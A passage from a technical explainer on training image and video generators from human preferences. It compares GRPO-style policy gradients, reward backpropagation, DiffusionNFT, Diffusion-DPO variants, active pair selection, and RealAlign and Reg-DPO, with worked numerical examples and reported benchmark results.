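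Besides the GenEval result, accuracy at writing requested text in pictures rose from 59% to 92%. After training on two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. These gains came from automatic checks with a right answer, so they are weak evidence of how well the method learns human taste. With PickScore as the reward and a small KL penalty, the average PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31.

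DanceGRPO applies the same idea to diffusion and flow models. All pictures or videos in a group start from the same noise, because Xue and colleagues found that different starting noise made video training unstable and let the model exploit the reward. Training also skips a random 40% of the denoising steps to save time. When there are several reward models, DanceGRPO computes an advantage from each and adds them, which prevents a reward with a larger scale from dominating.

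Adding a second reward can help, as it did with the image model FLUX. Training FLUX on the HPS-v2.1 preference score alone raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372, but lowered GenEval from 0.659 to 0.561 and made its pictures look oily. When CLIP's measure of prompt match was added as a reward, GenEval rose to 0.687 and the preference score rose less, to 0.343. In a test with 240 prompts, artists preferred the trained FLUX to the original.

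DanceGRPO has no KL penalty by default because its developers saw little difference without one. This appears to contradict Flow-GRPO's results, but DanceGRPO's developers also published examples in which different seeds gave similar pictures after training, which Flow-GRPO's penalty prevented. Dropping the penalty seems safe only if developers check for this loss of variety in other ways.

GRPO has spread quickly since. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists applications to video, speech and 3D generation.

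### One score for a whole picture or video

*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that GRPO gives every denoising step the same advantage. If an early step puts a cube on the wrong side of the picture, the later steps receive the same penalty even if they drew the cube perfectly.

Videos make this worse, because a fault may affect only one object in a few frames. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning*, trained HunyuanVideo-1.5 with four different reward models. Ordinary GRPO raised its score on VBench-2.0, an automatic video test, from 54.09 to between 54.18 and 54.82. Their method measures how sensitive the reward is to each part of the video and concentrates the update on the most sensitive parts. This raised the score to between 55.54 and 57.69. The sensitivity depends on the reward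 model and does not prove that a part caused the fault, but using it as a rough guide evidently worked much better than spreading the update evenly.

### Passing the reward's gradient back through the generator

A reward model that is a neural network can provide more than a score. It can also supply the derivative of the score with respect to every number in the picture. Reward backpropagation uses the chain rule to carry these derivatives back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters:

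dr/dθ = (dr/dx) · (dx/dθ)

where θ stands for the parameters and x for the finished picture. A policy gradient has to find out by trial that a brighter sky scores better, whereas the derivative gives this directly, for each pixel. Learning therefore needs far fewer pictures.

The cost is memory. Carrying derivatives through 50 denoising steps normally means keeping the intermediate results of 50 runs of the network. The three best-known methods, all from 2023, reduce this in different ways:

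- *ReFL*, from the team behind ImageReward, runs most of the steps without recording anything. At a randomly chosen late step it predicts the finished picture in one jump, scores it, and carries the derivatives back through that jump only.
- *DRaFT* can go back through every step. It trains only a small set of added parameters and stores few intermediate results, recomputing the rest when it needs them. A cheaper version goes back through only the last few steps, or just one.
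- *AlignProp* uses the same two savings and varies at random how many steps it goes back.

Backpropagating through only the last few steps limits what training can change, because the early steps settle the layout. Updating only the late steps can improve texture and colour but can hardly move a cube to the other side of a sphere. If backpropagation goes back further, derivatives may grow out of control or shrink to almost nothing over the long chain. For video, the reward model and the large network that decodes the frames must also fit in memory.

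Backpropagation requires a differentiable reward. A program that counts objects doesn't provide one, because its output jumps directly from one whole number to the next.

Training with the derivatives can also exploit flaws in the reward model. The derivatives point towards whatever change raises the score fastest, which may be a faint pattern that no person would notice or like. Ouyang and colleagues demonstrated a related problem by using PickScore's derivatives to steer pictures during generation, without training the generator. Weak steering made no visible difference, and strong steering produced obvious artifacts. Policy gradients can exploit the same flaws, but only after the generator happens to produce pictures that trigger them.

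### Training on noised copies of finished pictures

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs neither the probabilities of denoising steps nor the reward's derivatives. It returns to the ordinary training task of predicting the direction from a noised picture back to the finished one, but trains the network to go towards good pictures and away from bad ones.

The generator makes a group of pictures by any sampling method, and the reward model scores them. Developers then convert each score to a number w between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average picture. If differences of 0.3 or more count as extreme, the group that scored 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 gets values of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. For each picture they add noise, compute the true direction u back to it, and minimize

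w‖v − u‖² + (1 − w)‖(2v_old − v) − u‖²

where v is the new prediction and v_old the prediction of the model that generated the pictures. The expression 2v_old − v is the new prediction's mirror image on the other side of the old one. (This is the loss at one setting of a parameter that controls the strength of the update.)

Suppose that for one pixel v_old is 0.5 and u is 0.8. For the best picture, the loss is smallest when v is 0.8, so the prediction moves towards the picture. For the worst picture, the loss is smallest when the mirror image of v is 0.8, so v becomes 0.2 and the prediction moves the same distance away. For an average picture, v stays at 0.5. In real training, the network has to fit many such targets at once.

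Training requires storing only the finished pictures, not the noisy intermediate stages. Generation needs no added randomness either, so developers can use the sampler that gives the best pictures. But the rewards collapsed almost at once when the researchers removed the part of the loss that covers bad pictures. Training also collapsed when the model that generates the pictures copied every update immediately, so they made it follow the trained model with a delay.

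In four direct comparisons, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. It raised GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 rounds, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score of 0.24 exaggerates the gain because it was measured without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's effect on the picture. With guidance, the starting model scores 0.63. DiffusionNFT also made guidance unnecessary, which saves computation because guidance usually requires running the network twice per step. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the approach to generators that predict an average direction over a longer stretch.

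### How the methods compare

| | Policy gradients (DDPO, Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO) | Reward backpropagation (ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp) | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Generating many outputs per prompt | Memory for the denoising steps | Generating many outputs per prompt |
| Differentiable reward needed | No | Yes | No |
| Main source of instability | Erratic gradient estimates | Derivatives that explode or fade, and flaws in the reward model | Copying updates too quickly |
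| Example of a reported gain | GenEval from 0.63 to 0.95 (Flow-GRPO) | HPSv3 from 8.55 to 11.20 (AlignProp) | GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98 |

The policy-gradient methods need many GPUs. Liu and colleagues used 24 A800s, and DanceGRPO used 32 H800s for flow-based image models and 64 for text-to-video.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Xue and colleagues found that ReFL, which uses backpropagation, nearly matched their own method, DanceGRPO. The HPS-v2.1 score rose from 0.239 to 0.365 with DanceGRPO, 0.357 with ReFL and 0.297 with DDPO. But these figures only measure the score that the methods were trained to raise.

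In *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX to raise the HPSv3 preference score. They also checked image quality with MUSIQ, an automatic measure not used in training.

| | SD3 Medium: HPSv3 | SD3 Medium: MUSIQ | FLUX: HPSv3 | FLUX: MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.55 | 73.2 | 9.89 | 72.9 |
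| ReFL | 10.84 | 67.0 | 12.00 | 56.8 |
| AlignProp | 11.20 | 68.1 | 11.83 | 59.4 |
| Flow-GRPO | 10.26 | 74.3 | 12.06 | 75.9 |
| DiffusionNFT | 9.51 | 72.4 | 11.54 | 75.1 |
| Latent Reward Registers | 11.57 | 74.9 | 12.38 | 74.4 |

Backpropagation raised the preference score but lowered image quality on both models, especially FLUX. However, when ImageReward was the target, ReFL improved the MUSIQ quality score to 75.0 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so the loss of quality depends on the reward as well as the method.

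DiffusionNFT did worse than Flow-GRPO here, the reverse of what Zheng and colleagues reported. Each team was testing its own method against rivals, and such results depend heavily on how carefully the team tunes the rival methods. None of the figures in the table come from human raters.

Latent Reward Registers, the researchers' own method, is meant to combine the advantages of both approaches. A small added network uses the generator's internal signals to predict the final score while the picture is still mostly noise. The derivatives of this prediction provide a separate target for each denoising step, so training doesn't have to backpropagate through the whole chain. The method reached Flow-GRPO's HPSv3 scores with 14 to 33 times less GPU time. Its predictions are available early enough to influence the layout, but they are less accurate than scores for finished pictures. They agreed with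 human choices 68.3% of the time on average across four test sets, compared with 74.8% for HPSv3.

GRPO with a KL penalty is currently the safer choice for a reward model trained on human comparisons. DiffusionNFT is worth trying when generation takes up most of the training time. Backpropagation suits short training runs aimed at colour and texture, if people check the images often enough to stop training when quality starts to fall.

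## Training on the compared outputs without a reward model

Developers can train the generator directly on the compared outputs, without a reward model. They either train it to imitate the preferred outputs or use a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which also uses the rejected ones.

### Imitating the preferred outputs

The simplest approach is to fine-tune the generator on the winner of each comparison, as if it were a demonstration. For the prompt about a red cube to the left of a blue sphere, developers would add picture A, which has the cube on the correct side, to the fine-tuning set and discard picture B.

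Deleting the rejected output, B, removes the evidence of why A won, so training the model to imitate A also reinforces the flat lighting that made A less pretty than B.

Imitation also treats every preferred picture as a good example, even though it was only judged better than one other picture. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, trained the image model SDXL on Pick-a-Pic, where many of the pictures came from older and weaker generators. Imitating the preferred pictures lowered SDXL's automatic preference scores, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised them. The likely reason is that imitation makes a strong generator's pictures more like those of the weaker generators, while DPO can still learn what makes a picture better from the difference between two weak ones.

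A rejected output helps only if it adds information. Developers could pair each demonstration with a fresh output from the generator and count that output as rejected without asking anyone. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the loss is linear in the log probabilities, training on such pairs changes the generator, on average, exactly as imitating the demonstrations alone would. The pushes away from the generator's own outputs cancel out because its probabilities always add up to 1. The proof doesn't cover DITTO, which uses similar pairs but trains with DPO's nonlinear loss.

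### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the ideal generator under the KL-penalized objective, whose probability for a picture x is p_ref(x | c) · e^(r(x, c)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x, c) = β ln [p(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)] + β ln Z

Every generator therefore implies a set of scores for which it would be ideal. A picture has a high implied score if the generator makes it more often than the reference model does.

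Nobody can compute Z, which sums over all possible pictures. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both pictures because they share a prompt. It cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = β ln [p(A) / p_ref(A)] − β ln [p(B) / p_ref(B)]

If the rater preferred A, the loss is the same as for a reward model:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The scores now come from the generator's own probabilities, so reducing the loss trains the generator. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced this derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, for any set of scores there is a generator that matches them, apart from a constant for each prompt that comparisons can't determine.

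Suppose the true scores are again 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. With β at 1, the average loss is lowest when the generator's ratio of A's probability to B's is e^0.8, or about 2.2, times the reference model's ratio. With β at 0.1, it is lowest at e^8, or about 3,000, times the reference model's ratio. A smaller β therefore allows larger changes from the reference model, as in reinforcement learning.

Each training step raises the log probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. As when training a reward model, human choices that contradict the current scores have the largest effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that their language model could degenerate without this weighting.

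The reference model should be the one that produced the pairs. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the preferred outputs and use the result as the reference. Imitation therefore often comes before DPO, and SAM 3D's developers also used raters' choices for both.

### Denoising errors in place of probabilities

Since a diffusion model can't cheaply supply the probabilities in this loss, Wallace and colleagues published Diffusion-DPO in 2023, which replaces them with errors in predicting noise. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, restate the argument:

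1. Replace the probability of the finished picture with the probability of a whole denoising path that ends in it.
2. Move the average over paths and steps outside the logarithm. This gives an upper bound on the loss, so that training can use one random step at a time.
3. The generator's own paths to a given picture are unknown. Approximate them by adding noise to the picture, as in ordinary diffusion training.

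The probability of one step then depends on a squared prediction error. In each round of training, the computer adds noise to A and B at a randomly chosen level and has both the generator and the reference model predict that noise. With e for the generator's squared error and e_ref for the reference model's, the loss is

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−m)]

m = −w · [(e(A) − e_ref(A)) − (e(B) − e_ref(B))]

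where w is a weight that includes β, and the e raised to −m is the usual constant. The loss falls when the generator improves on A, relative to the reference model, by more than it improves on B.

Take a weight of 100. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.104 on the preferred picture and 0.116 on the rejected one.

| | Error on preferred | Error on rejected | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.104 | 0.116 | 0 | 0.69 |
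| Preferred improves | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Both get worse | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

In the second row, the generator has become better at the preferred picture by 0.004 and worse at the rejected one by the same amount. In the third row, it has become worse at the preferred picture by 0.006 and at the rejected one by 0.014. The two changes differ by 0.008 in both rows, so the loss is the same, although the generator in the third row is worse than the original at producing what people liked.

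Weights used in practice are much larger. *Adjoint Matching* reports that weights of 2,000 to 5,000 worked well for Diffusion-DPO's developers, and Li and colleagues give 2,500 as an example. With a weight of 2,500, a difference of 0.0003 has the same effect as a difference of 0.008 in the table. This makes the updates volatile, and Li and colleagues note that developers compensate with tiny learning rates, around 10⁻⁸.

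For a flow model, the same loss uses errors in the predicted direction. If t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished picture, the squared noise error equals t² times the squared direction error, so converting the loss directly multiplies the weight by t². Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this weighting on a video model in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, and the model produced visual artifacts and exploited the reward. A constant weight was more stable and worked better on every quality they measured.

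The shrinking weight did harm because a small weight lets the model move further from the reference. A quarter of the way along, t² is 0.0625, so a weight of 100 becomes 6.25. The errors must then differ by 0.128 instead of 0.008 to bring the loss down to 0.37, so training keeps pushing the model away from the reference at the noisiest steps. Kang and colleagues found a related imbalance in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the implied scores are smallest at the noisy steps that determine the layout. They raised the weight at those steps and sampled them more often.

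Many generators that make a picture in only a few steps provide no usable probabilities, even for single steps, so *FestDPO* estimates the probabilities from samples. The generator being trained and the reference model each produce a batch of pictures for the prompt, and a pretrained image network converts these to lists of features. If many of a generator's pictures lie close to A in this feature space, the method assigns A a high probability under that generator. These estimates go into the ordinary DPO loss. In a human study on 80 prompts, the method received higher ratings than two other ways of training few-step generators on pairs.

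### When the preferred outputs get worse

The case in the third row of the table occurs in practice. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked both errors while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The gap between them widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise, and over long runs the pictures developed oversaturated colours and texture artifacts.

Li and colleagues show from its gradient that the loss for a flow or diffusion model has the form of a loss for imitating the preferred output minus a loss for imitating the rejected one. The subtracted loss is a squared error, which can grow without limit. The two outputs also share a prompt and often much of their content, so making the network worse at removing noise from a rejected picture of a cube and a sphere probably makes it worse at generating cubes and spheres in general.

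Fu and colleagues reduce the push away from the rejected output whenever it would harm the preferred one. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two errors, the directions in which each error rises fastest. A training step moves the parameters along −g_A + λg_B, where λ is 1 in ordinary DPO. For a small step, the error on A changes in proportion to

−g_A · g_A + λ(g_A · g_B)

so it doesn't rise as long as

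λ ≤ (g_A · g_A) / (g_A · g_B)

If g_A · g_B is zero or negative, the push does no harm and λ stays at 1.

Suppose each gradient has two numbers, (1, 0) for A and (2, 1) for B. Then g_A · g_A is 1 and g_A · g_B is 2. With λ at 1, the error on A rises. With λ at the limit of 0.5, the error on A stays the same while the error on B rises, so the gap widens. Fu and colleagues multiply the limit by a safety factor, 1 − μ. With μ at 0.6, λ falls to 0.2 and the error on A falls, but the error on B falls faster and the gap narrows. The safety factor therefore protects the preferred picture but reduces how much the model learns from the rejected one.

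Computing the exact gradients for all the network's parameters would lengthen a training step from 183 to 314 seconds. Fu and colleagues instead use the gradients with respect to the network's output, which keeps the step at 184 seconds and produces nearly identical scores. This makes the safeguard approximate, and even with exact gradients it holds only for small steps.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguarded version beat plain Diffusion-DPO in 67.9% of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scorers. The researchers set μ to 0.9 for that model, which suppresses much of the push away from rejected pictures, and the result scored about as well as plain imitation. The safeguard clearly prevents damage, but this experiment is weak evidence that the model learned much from the rejected pictures.

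Baidu's ERNIE team had the same problem when training a released 8-billion-parameter flow model on human-annotated pairs. According to the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), the model lowered its loss by greatly increasing the error on rejected pictures, which often led to collapse. The team added the ordinary training loss for both pictures, weighted 0.35 for the preferred one and 0.15 for the rejected one. In the table's example, this adds 0.053 to the loss in the second row and 0.058 in the third, so the two generators no longer have the same loss.

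Li and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that DPO stops learning from a pair too early. With a weight of 2,500, the loss for a pair soon falls almost to zero, and the pair stops improving fine detail. Their method, Linear-DPO, shrinks the update linearly as the gap grows, down to a small minimum. It also replaces the frozen reference model with a slowly moving average of the generator. Linear-DPO beat Diffusion-DPO on nearly all the automatic scores they reported for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

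The two diagnoses are compatible. A loss that measures only the gap can give too little weight to many pairs the model could still learn from, while other pairs damage the model. Updating the reference is risky, though. When Kang and colleagues replaced it with the current generator every 32 steps, the model could no longer make plausible pictures. They therefore stop updating the reference once it has drifted a set distance from the original. With this rule and their changes to the noisy steps, the average win rate against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, scored automatically, rose from 69% to 79% on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

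For any of these methods, developers should plot the error on preferred outputs separately from the loss. If this error rises above the reference model's and stays there, a falling loss does not show that the model is improving.

### Why a reward model can still help

Training a reward model first seems wasteful. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, and new outputs from the generator contain no new human judgments, so the extra step can lose information but can't add any. Swamy and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions, training with or without a reward model produces the same generator. The reward model and the generator must be able to express exactly the same set of scores, training must find the true optimum of each loss, and the network must be able to represent the ideal generator.

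The researchers then compared the routes experimentally on the Reddit summarization task of Stiennon and colleagues, using the Pythia family of language models. For *offline* training, they ran DPO on the fixed human comparisons. For *online* training, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the generator, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst. They then ran DPO on these pairs. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same settings and number of training steps.

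Online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by GPT-4o, and this advantage stayed roughly constant when the researchers used smaller fractions of the human data. A round of online training with no new human answers also improved a model that had already gone through offline DPO.

Several explanations failed further tests:

- *More varied training prompts.* Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely changed the result.
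- *A reward model that benefits from more varied data.* Online training still improved the offline model when all the comparisons came from a single generator.
- *Exploiting GPT-4o's tastes.* Online training also improved the mathematical objective itself, which doesn't involve GPT-4o.

The explanation that has not been ruled out is that judging outputs is easier to learn than generating them. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing the right turn at every junction. A network can therefore learn to judge from fewer comparisons, and online training then searches for a generator whose outputs the learned judge scores highly. DPO has to learn generation directly from the same few comparisons.

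Two results on the original task fit this account. Reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than the scores implied by a generator trained with DPO. A reward model much smaller than the generator also picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one as large as the generator.

If this account is right, the advantage should also vanish when judging is as hard as generating. For two-word summaries, which need little planning, online training added about one point at most. Another test scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A judge would have to know that human-written summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training added nothing in this test, although the model hadn't reached its limit, since a second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly.

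This is good evidence for summarization, but the researchers did not test image models. Two-word summaries may also just leave less room for improvement. The explanation is plausible for images because checking that a cube is to the left of a sphere looks much easier than drawing the scene.

### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

A fixed collection is easy to reuse, but it goes out of date as generators improve. Li and colleagues therefore used Pick-a-Pic for the older Stable Diffusion models but switched to newer, better pictures from HPDv3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

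Pairs freshly sampled from the generator reflect its current behavior, but they can't include anything better than its best attempt. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) contrasts the imperfect pairs sampled from its current model with the curated, high-quality pairs used in the original Diffusion-DPO. Images from outside the generator, such as the reference images in Qwen's protocol, are more useful when the generator never succeeds at a prompt.

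Flow-GRPO compares offline and online DPO on an image model. Both versions generated a group of pictures per prompt and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. In the offline version, the original model made all the pictures. Every 40 steps, the online version updated the model that made them. Online DPO did better than offline DPO and came second only to the paper's own method. It was sensitive to β, and very small values could make training collapse.

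This supports using fresh pairs but doesn't test the explanation from the summarization study. An automatic scorer labelled the new pictures, and the researchers measured success with the same kind of score. The online version therefore received new information about the measure used to evaluate it, whereas the reward model in the summarization study had only the old human comparisons to learn from.

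Online DPO can also deteriorate if it runs for too long. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) compares it with a version of GRPO on a discrete flow model, a generator that changes tokens in steps. With PickScore as the reward and no KL penalty, DPO raised the score faster than GRPO at first, but its score fell steadily after 700 training steps.

### Choosing between the two routes

DPO on fixed pairs suits a team that has recent comparisons of its own generator's outputs and wants a limited improvement with little computation. It also suits qualities that are hard to define, such as a house style, because the team doesn't have to turn them into an explicit score. The ERNIE team needed only a few DPO steps, which also gave the model little opportunity to exploit the loss.

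A reward model is worth the extra work if training must cover many prompts that nobody has rated, or if the team will soon replace the generator and wants to keep using the old comparisons. Reinforcement learning also has an advantage when outputs can be checked automatically against a right answer, such as the number of objects in an image, because these checks can supply unlimited feedback without raters.

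A team that starts with DPO can add a reward model later without collecting more data. It can train a small reward model on the same comparisons, use it to pick the best and worst of several new outputs for each prompt, and run DPO again on those pairs. This worked for summaries. For pictures, it takes little effort to try on a few hundred prompts before asking people to compare the result with the first DPO model.

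## Reducing the number of human comparisons

Developers can collect fewer human judgments by asking only about the most informative pairs, by constructing pairs whose winner they already know, or by letting a model judge. For image and video generators, the evidence is strongest for constructed pairs. Choosing informative pairs cut the number of answers tenfold in one language-model experiment but made almost no difference in another.

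### Choosing the most informative pairs

A human comparison improves a reward model little if the model could already predict the answer, or if the outputs are so alike that raters choose at random. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models helps to find more informative pairs. Suppose four models put the chance that picture A beats picture B at 10%, 90%, 20% and 80%. The average is 50% and the variance is 0.125, so some of the models are badly wrong and a rater's answer will correct them. If all four predict 50%, the average is the same but the variance is zero, and another answer would change the models little.

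*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to train a 9-billion-parameter language model. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, giving 120 possible pairs. A reward model with 100 small output networks predicted the winner of each pair, and the researchers requested an answer only for the pair with the highest variance. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

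With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000. It updated the language model and the reward model after every 64 comparisons, whereas ordinary training collected all its comparisons on the original model's responses. Frequent updates with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than ordinary training, so pair selection accounts for only part of the gain. Simulated raters made all the comparisons, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes, so real raters would probably be less helpful. The researchers' forecast of a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

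*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that selecting which pairs to compare gave no meaningful improvement in win rate over choosing them at random, and made each round take about 20 times as long. The experiments used online DPO on four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, with other models as judges. Selection did help one model, Gemma-2B, which lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs but kept it with selected ones.

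The two studies tested very different rules. Oh and colleagues first picked the prompts for which the model's output was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap between DPO's implied scores. A large gap means the model already predicts a clear winner, which is nearly the opposite of disagreement, so their result is weak evidence against selecting by disagreement.

Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement has also had mixed results. In the 2017 experiments with robots and games, it worsened results on some tasks. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) got its best results from double Thompson sampling, which draws two reward models at random from the ensemble and pairs the response each scores highest. Choosing the highest-variance pair did much worse with the same uncertainty estimates, probably because reward models can disagree strongly about two bad responses, and learning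 which is less bad is of little use.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend pairs with moderate differences in score that together cover many kinds of output. A simple case shows why moderate differences help. Suppose the score is one feature of the picture multiplied by an unknown weight, and two pictures differ by d in that feature. The information that one answer gives about the weight is

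P(1 − P) · d²

where P is the chance that the first picture wins. If the true weight is 1, the information is 0 for d = 0, 0.20 for d = 1, 0.44 for d = 2.4 and 0.17 for d = 5. Identical pictures reveal nothing about the weight, and very different ones have a predictable winner. This fits the earlier finding that a simulated walker learned little from the pairs on which a crowd agreed most.

Real raters also find some informative pairs hard to judge, as in the earlier example of a car's merging speed, and *SoliReward* (2025) warns of a similar problem with videos of nearly equal quality. Simulated raters don't get tired or confused by such pairs, so tests with them may overstate how many comparisons a method saves. However, *ActiveDPO* (2025) points out that human answers usually cost far more than computing, so even a slow selection method can save money overall if it reduces the number of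 answers needed.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text. For image generators, *UniFL* (2024) selected informative and varied prompts instead of pairs, and the generator overfitted to the reward model later than it did with random prompts. Selecting prompts this way made better use of an existing reward model, but *UniFL* didn't test whether fewer human comparisons would suffice.

*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reduced the human feedback needed to train an image generator by changing which pictures people see. A person marks each picture in a batch as good or bad and picks the best one. A small network learns from these marks, and each picture's similarity to the best one becomes its reward. The next batch starts from random noise close to the noise that produced the good pictures, so the person sees fewer very poor pictures. HERO corrected malformed bodies with a quarter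 of the feedback that the best earlier method needed, and handled tasks such as counting with about 500 judgments. For a first image project, random pairs from the current generator are still the sensible default, and selecting which pictures to show is an experiment to try once the basic process works.

### Photographs against repainted copies

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, argue that the better of two flawed images is a poor guide for training. Many winning images in Pick-a-Pic have unnatural colours or implausible details. If one picture shows a hand with six fingers and the other a hand with seven, raters may rightly choose the first, but neither picture shows the model a normal hand. The earlier results with SDXL suggest that this problem matters more when a model is trained to imitate the winners than when it is trained with DPO.

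Their method, RealAlign, uses professional photographs as the preferred outputs and makes the rejected ones automatically:

1. Start with 25,096 photographs from HPDv3 and keep the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness.
2. Use one network to find the most eye-catching region of each photograph, and an old inpainting model, based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, to repaint that region from the caption. The repainted part usually looks worse or matches the caption less well.
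3. Discard pairs in which PickScore rates the photograph less than 0.02 above its copy, which leaves 4,041.
4. Keep the 512 pairs whose photographs have the highest PickScores.

The whole process takes about 52 hours on one consumer GPU. Because the background and layout stay the same, the two pictures in a pair differ mainly in the repainted region.

Training has two stages. In the first, the generator learns to remove noise from the photographs better than from its own current pictures, with both errors measured relative to the reference model. This moves it towards the photographs before it trains on any repainted copies. The second stage is ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the 512 pairs, with the model from the first stage as both the starting point and the reference.

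Chen and colleagues compared the result with Diffusion-DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic. DeQA is an automatic measure of image quality.

| | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| with Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| with RealAlign, 512 pairs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
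| with Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| with RealAlign, 512 pairs | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

Comparing 512 pairs with 851,000 exaggerates the reduction in human comparisons. RealAlign used PickScore, which was trained on more than half a million human comparisons, to filter its pairs and then as one of the metrics for its results. HPSv3 was trained on a dataset that uses such photographs to mark the top of the scale, so it may give higher scores to a generator trained on them. But RealAlign still improved every score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without any of the filters, so the method doesn't depend on filtering with PickScore. Diffusion-DPO also lowered the newer model's DeQA score, as one would expect if many of the Pick-a-Pic winners were worse than the images that model already produced.

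On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first stage alone raised HPSv3 to 6.83 and DeQA to 3.75, while the second stage alone raised them to 6.11 and 3.93. Most of the gain in predicted preference thus came from moving towards the photographs, and most of the gain in image quality came from the repainted copies. Local repainting wasn't essential, since using whole pictures generated from the captions as the rejected outputs worked nearly as well.

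The photographs weren't essential either. When the researchers replaced them with popular AI-generated pictures from the sharing site Civitai, every score was higher than with photographs. Using Pick-a-Pic pictures instead also gave higher preference scores than photographs, but left the DeQA score slightly below its starting value. The quality of the preferred examples evidently matters more than whether they are photographs.

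In a study with 18 people and 60 prompts, participants preferred the RealAlign version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to both the original and the Diffusion-DPO version. Training on photographs didn't worsen results in other styles. The majority preferred RealAlign to the original on 11 of 15 anime prompts and 11 of 15 concept-art prompts. They preferred it to Diffusion-DPO on 9 of the anime prompts and 10 of the concept-art prompts, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

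RealAlign uses photographs as a kind of demonstration. It needs fewer human comparisons because it draws on existing skilled work, so it suits fields with large archives of good examples.

### Real videos against generated ones

Human comparisons of videos are especially slow to collect. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators took about 20 seconds per five-second video and about 10 days to label 9,788 pairs. Only 10.9% of the data had both a clear difference and a good winner.

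The researchers used real videos as the preferred outputs. For each one, the video model Wan2.1 generated a rejected version from a reference frame and a caption. They trained one copy of the model with DPO on 4,932 of these pairs and another on the same number of human-labelled pairs. Evaluators rated the visual quality of the copy trained on real-video pairs better in 217 test cases, equal in 183 and worse in 95, a win rate of 62% with ties counted as half. Training on both sets together gave worse results than training on the real-video pairs alone, although it used twice as much data.

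In longer training, however, plain DPO raised the errors on both preferred and rejected videos, as it had with images, and the output became a grid-like blur. Like the ERNIE team's fix, Reg-DPO adds an imitation loss, but only on the real video and with a weight that varies with the strength of the DPO update. By default, the pull towards the real video is twice as strong as the push away from the generated one.

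In visual quality, Reg-DPO beat plain fine-tuning on the same real videos in 258 cases, tied in 95 and lost in 142. Fine-tuning also made the generated videos more static, reducing an automatic measure of motion from 0.52 to 0.47, while Reg-DPO raised it to 0.54. The model therefore learned something from the rejected videos that it did not learn by imitating the real ones.

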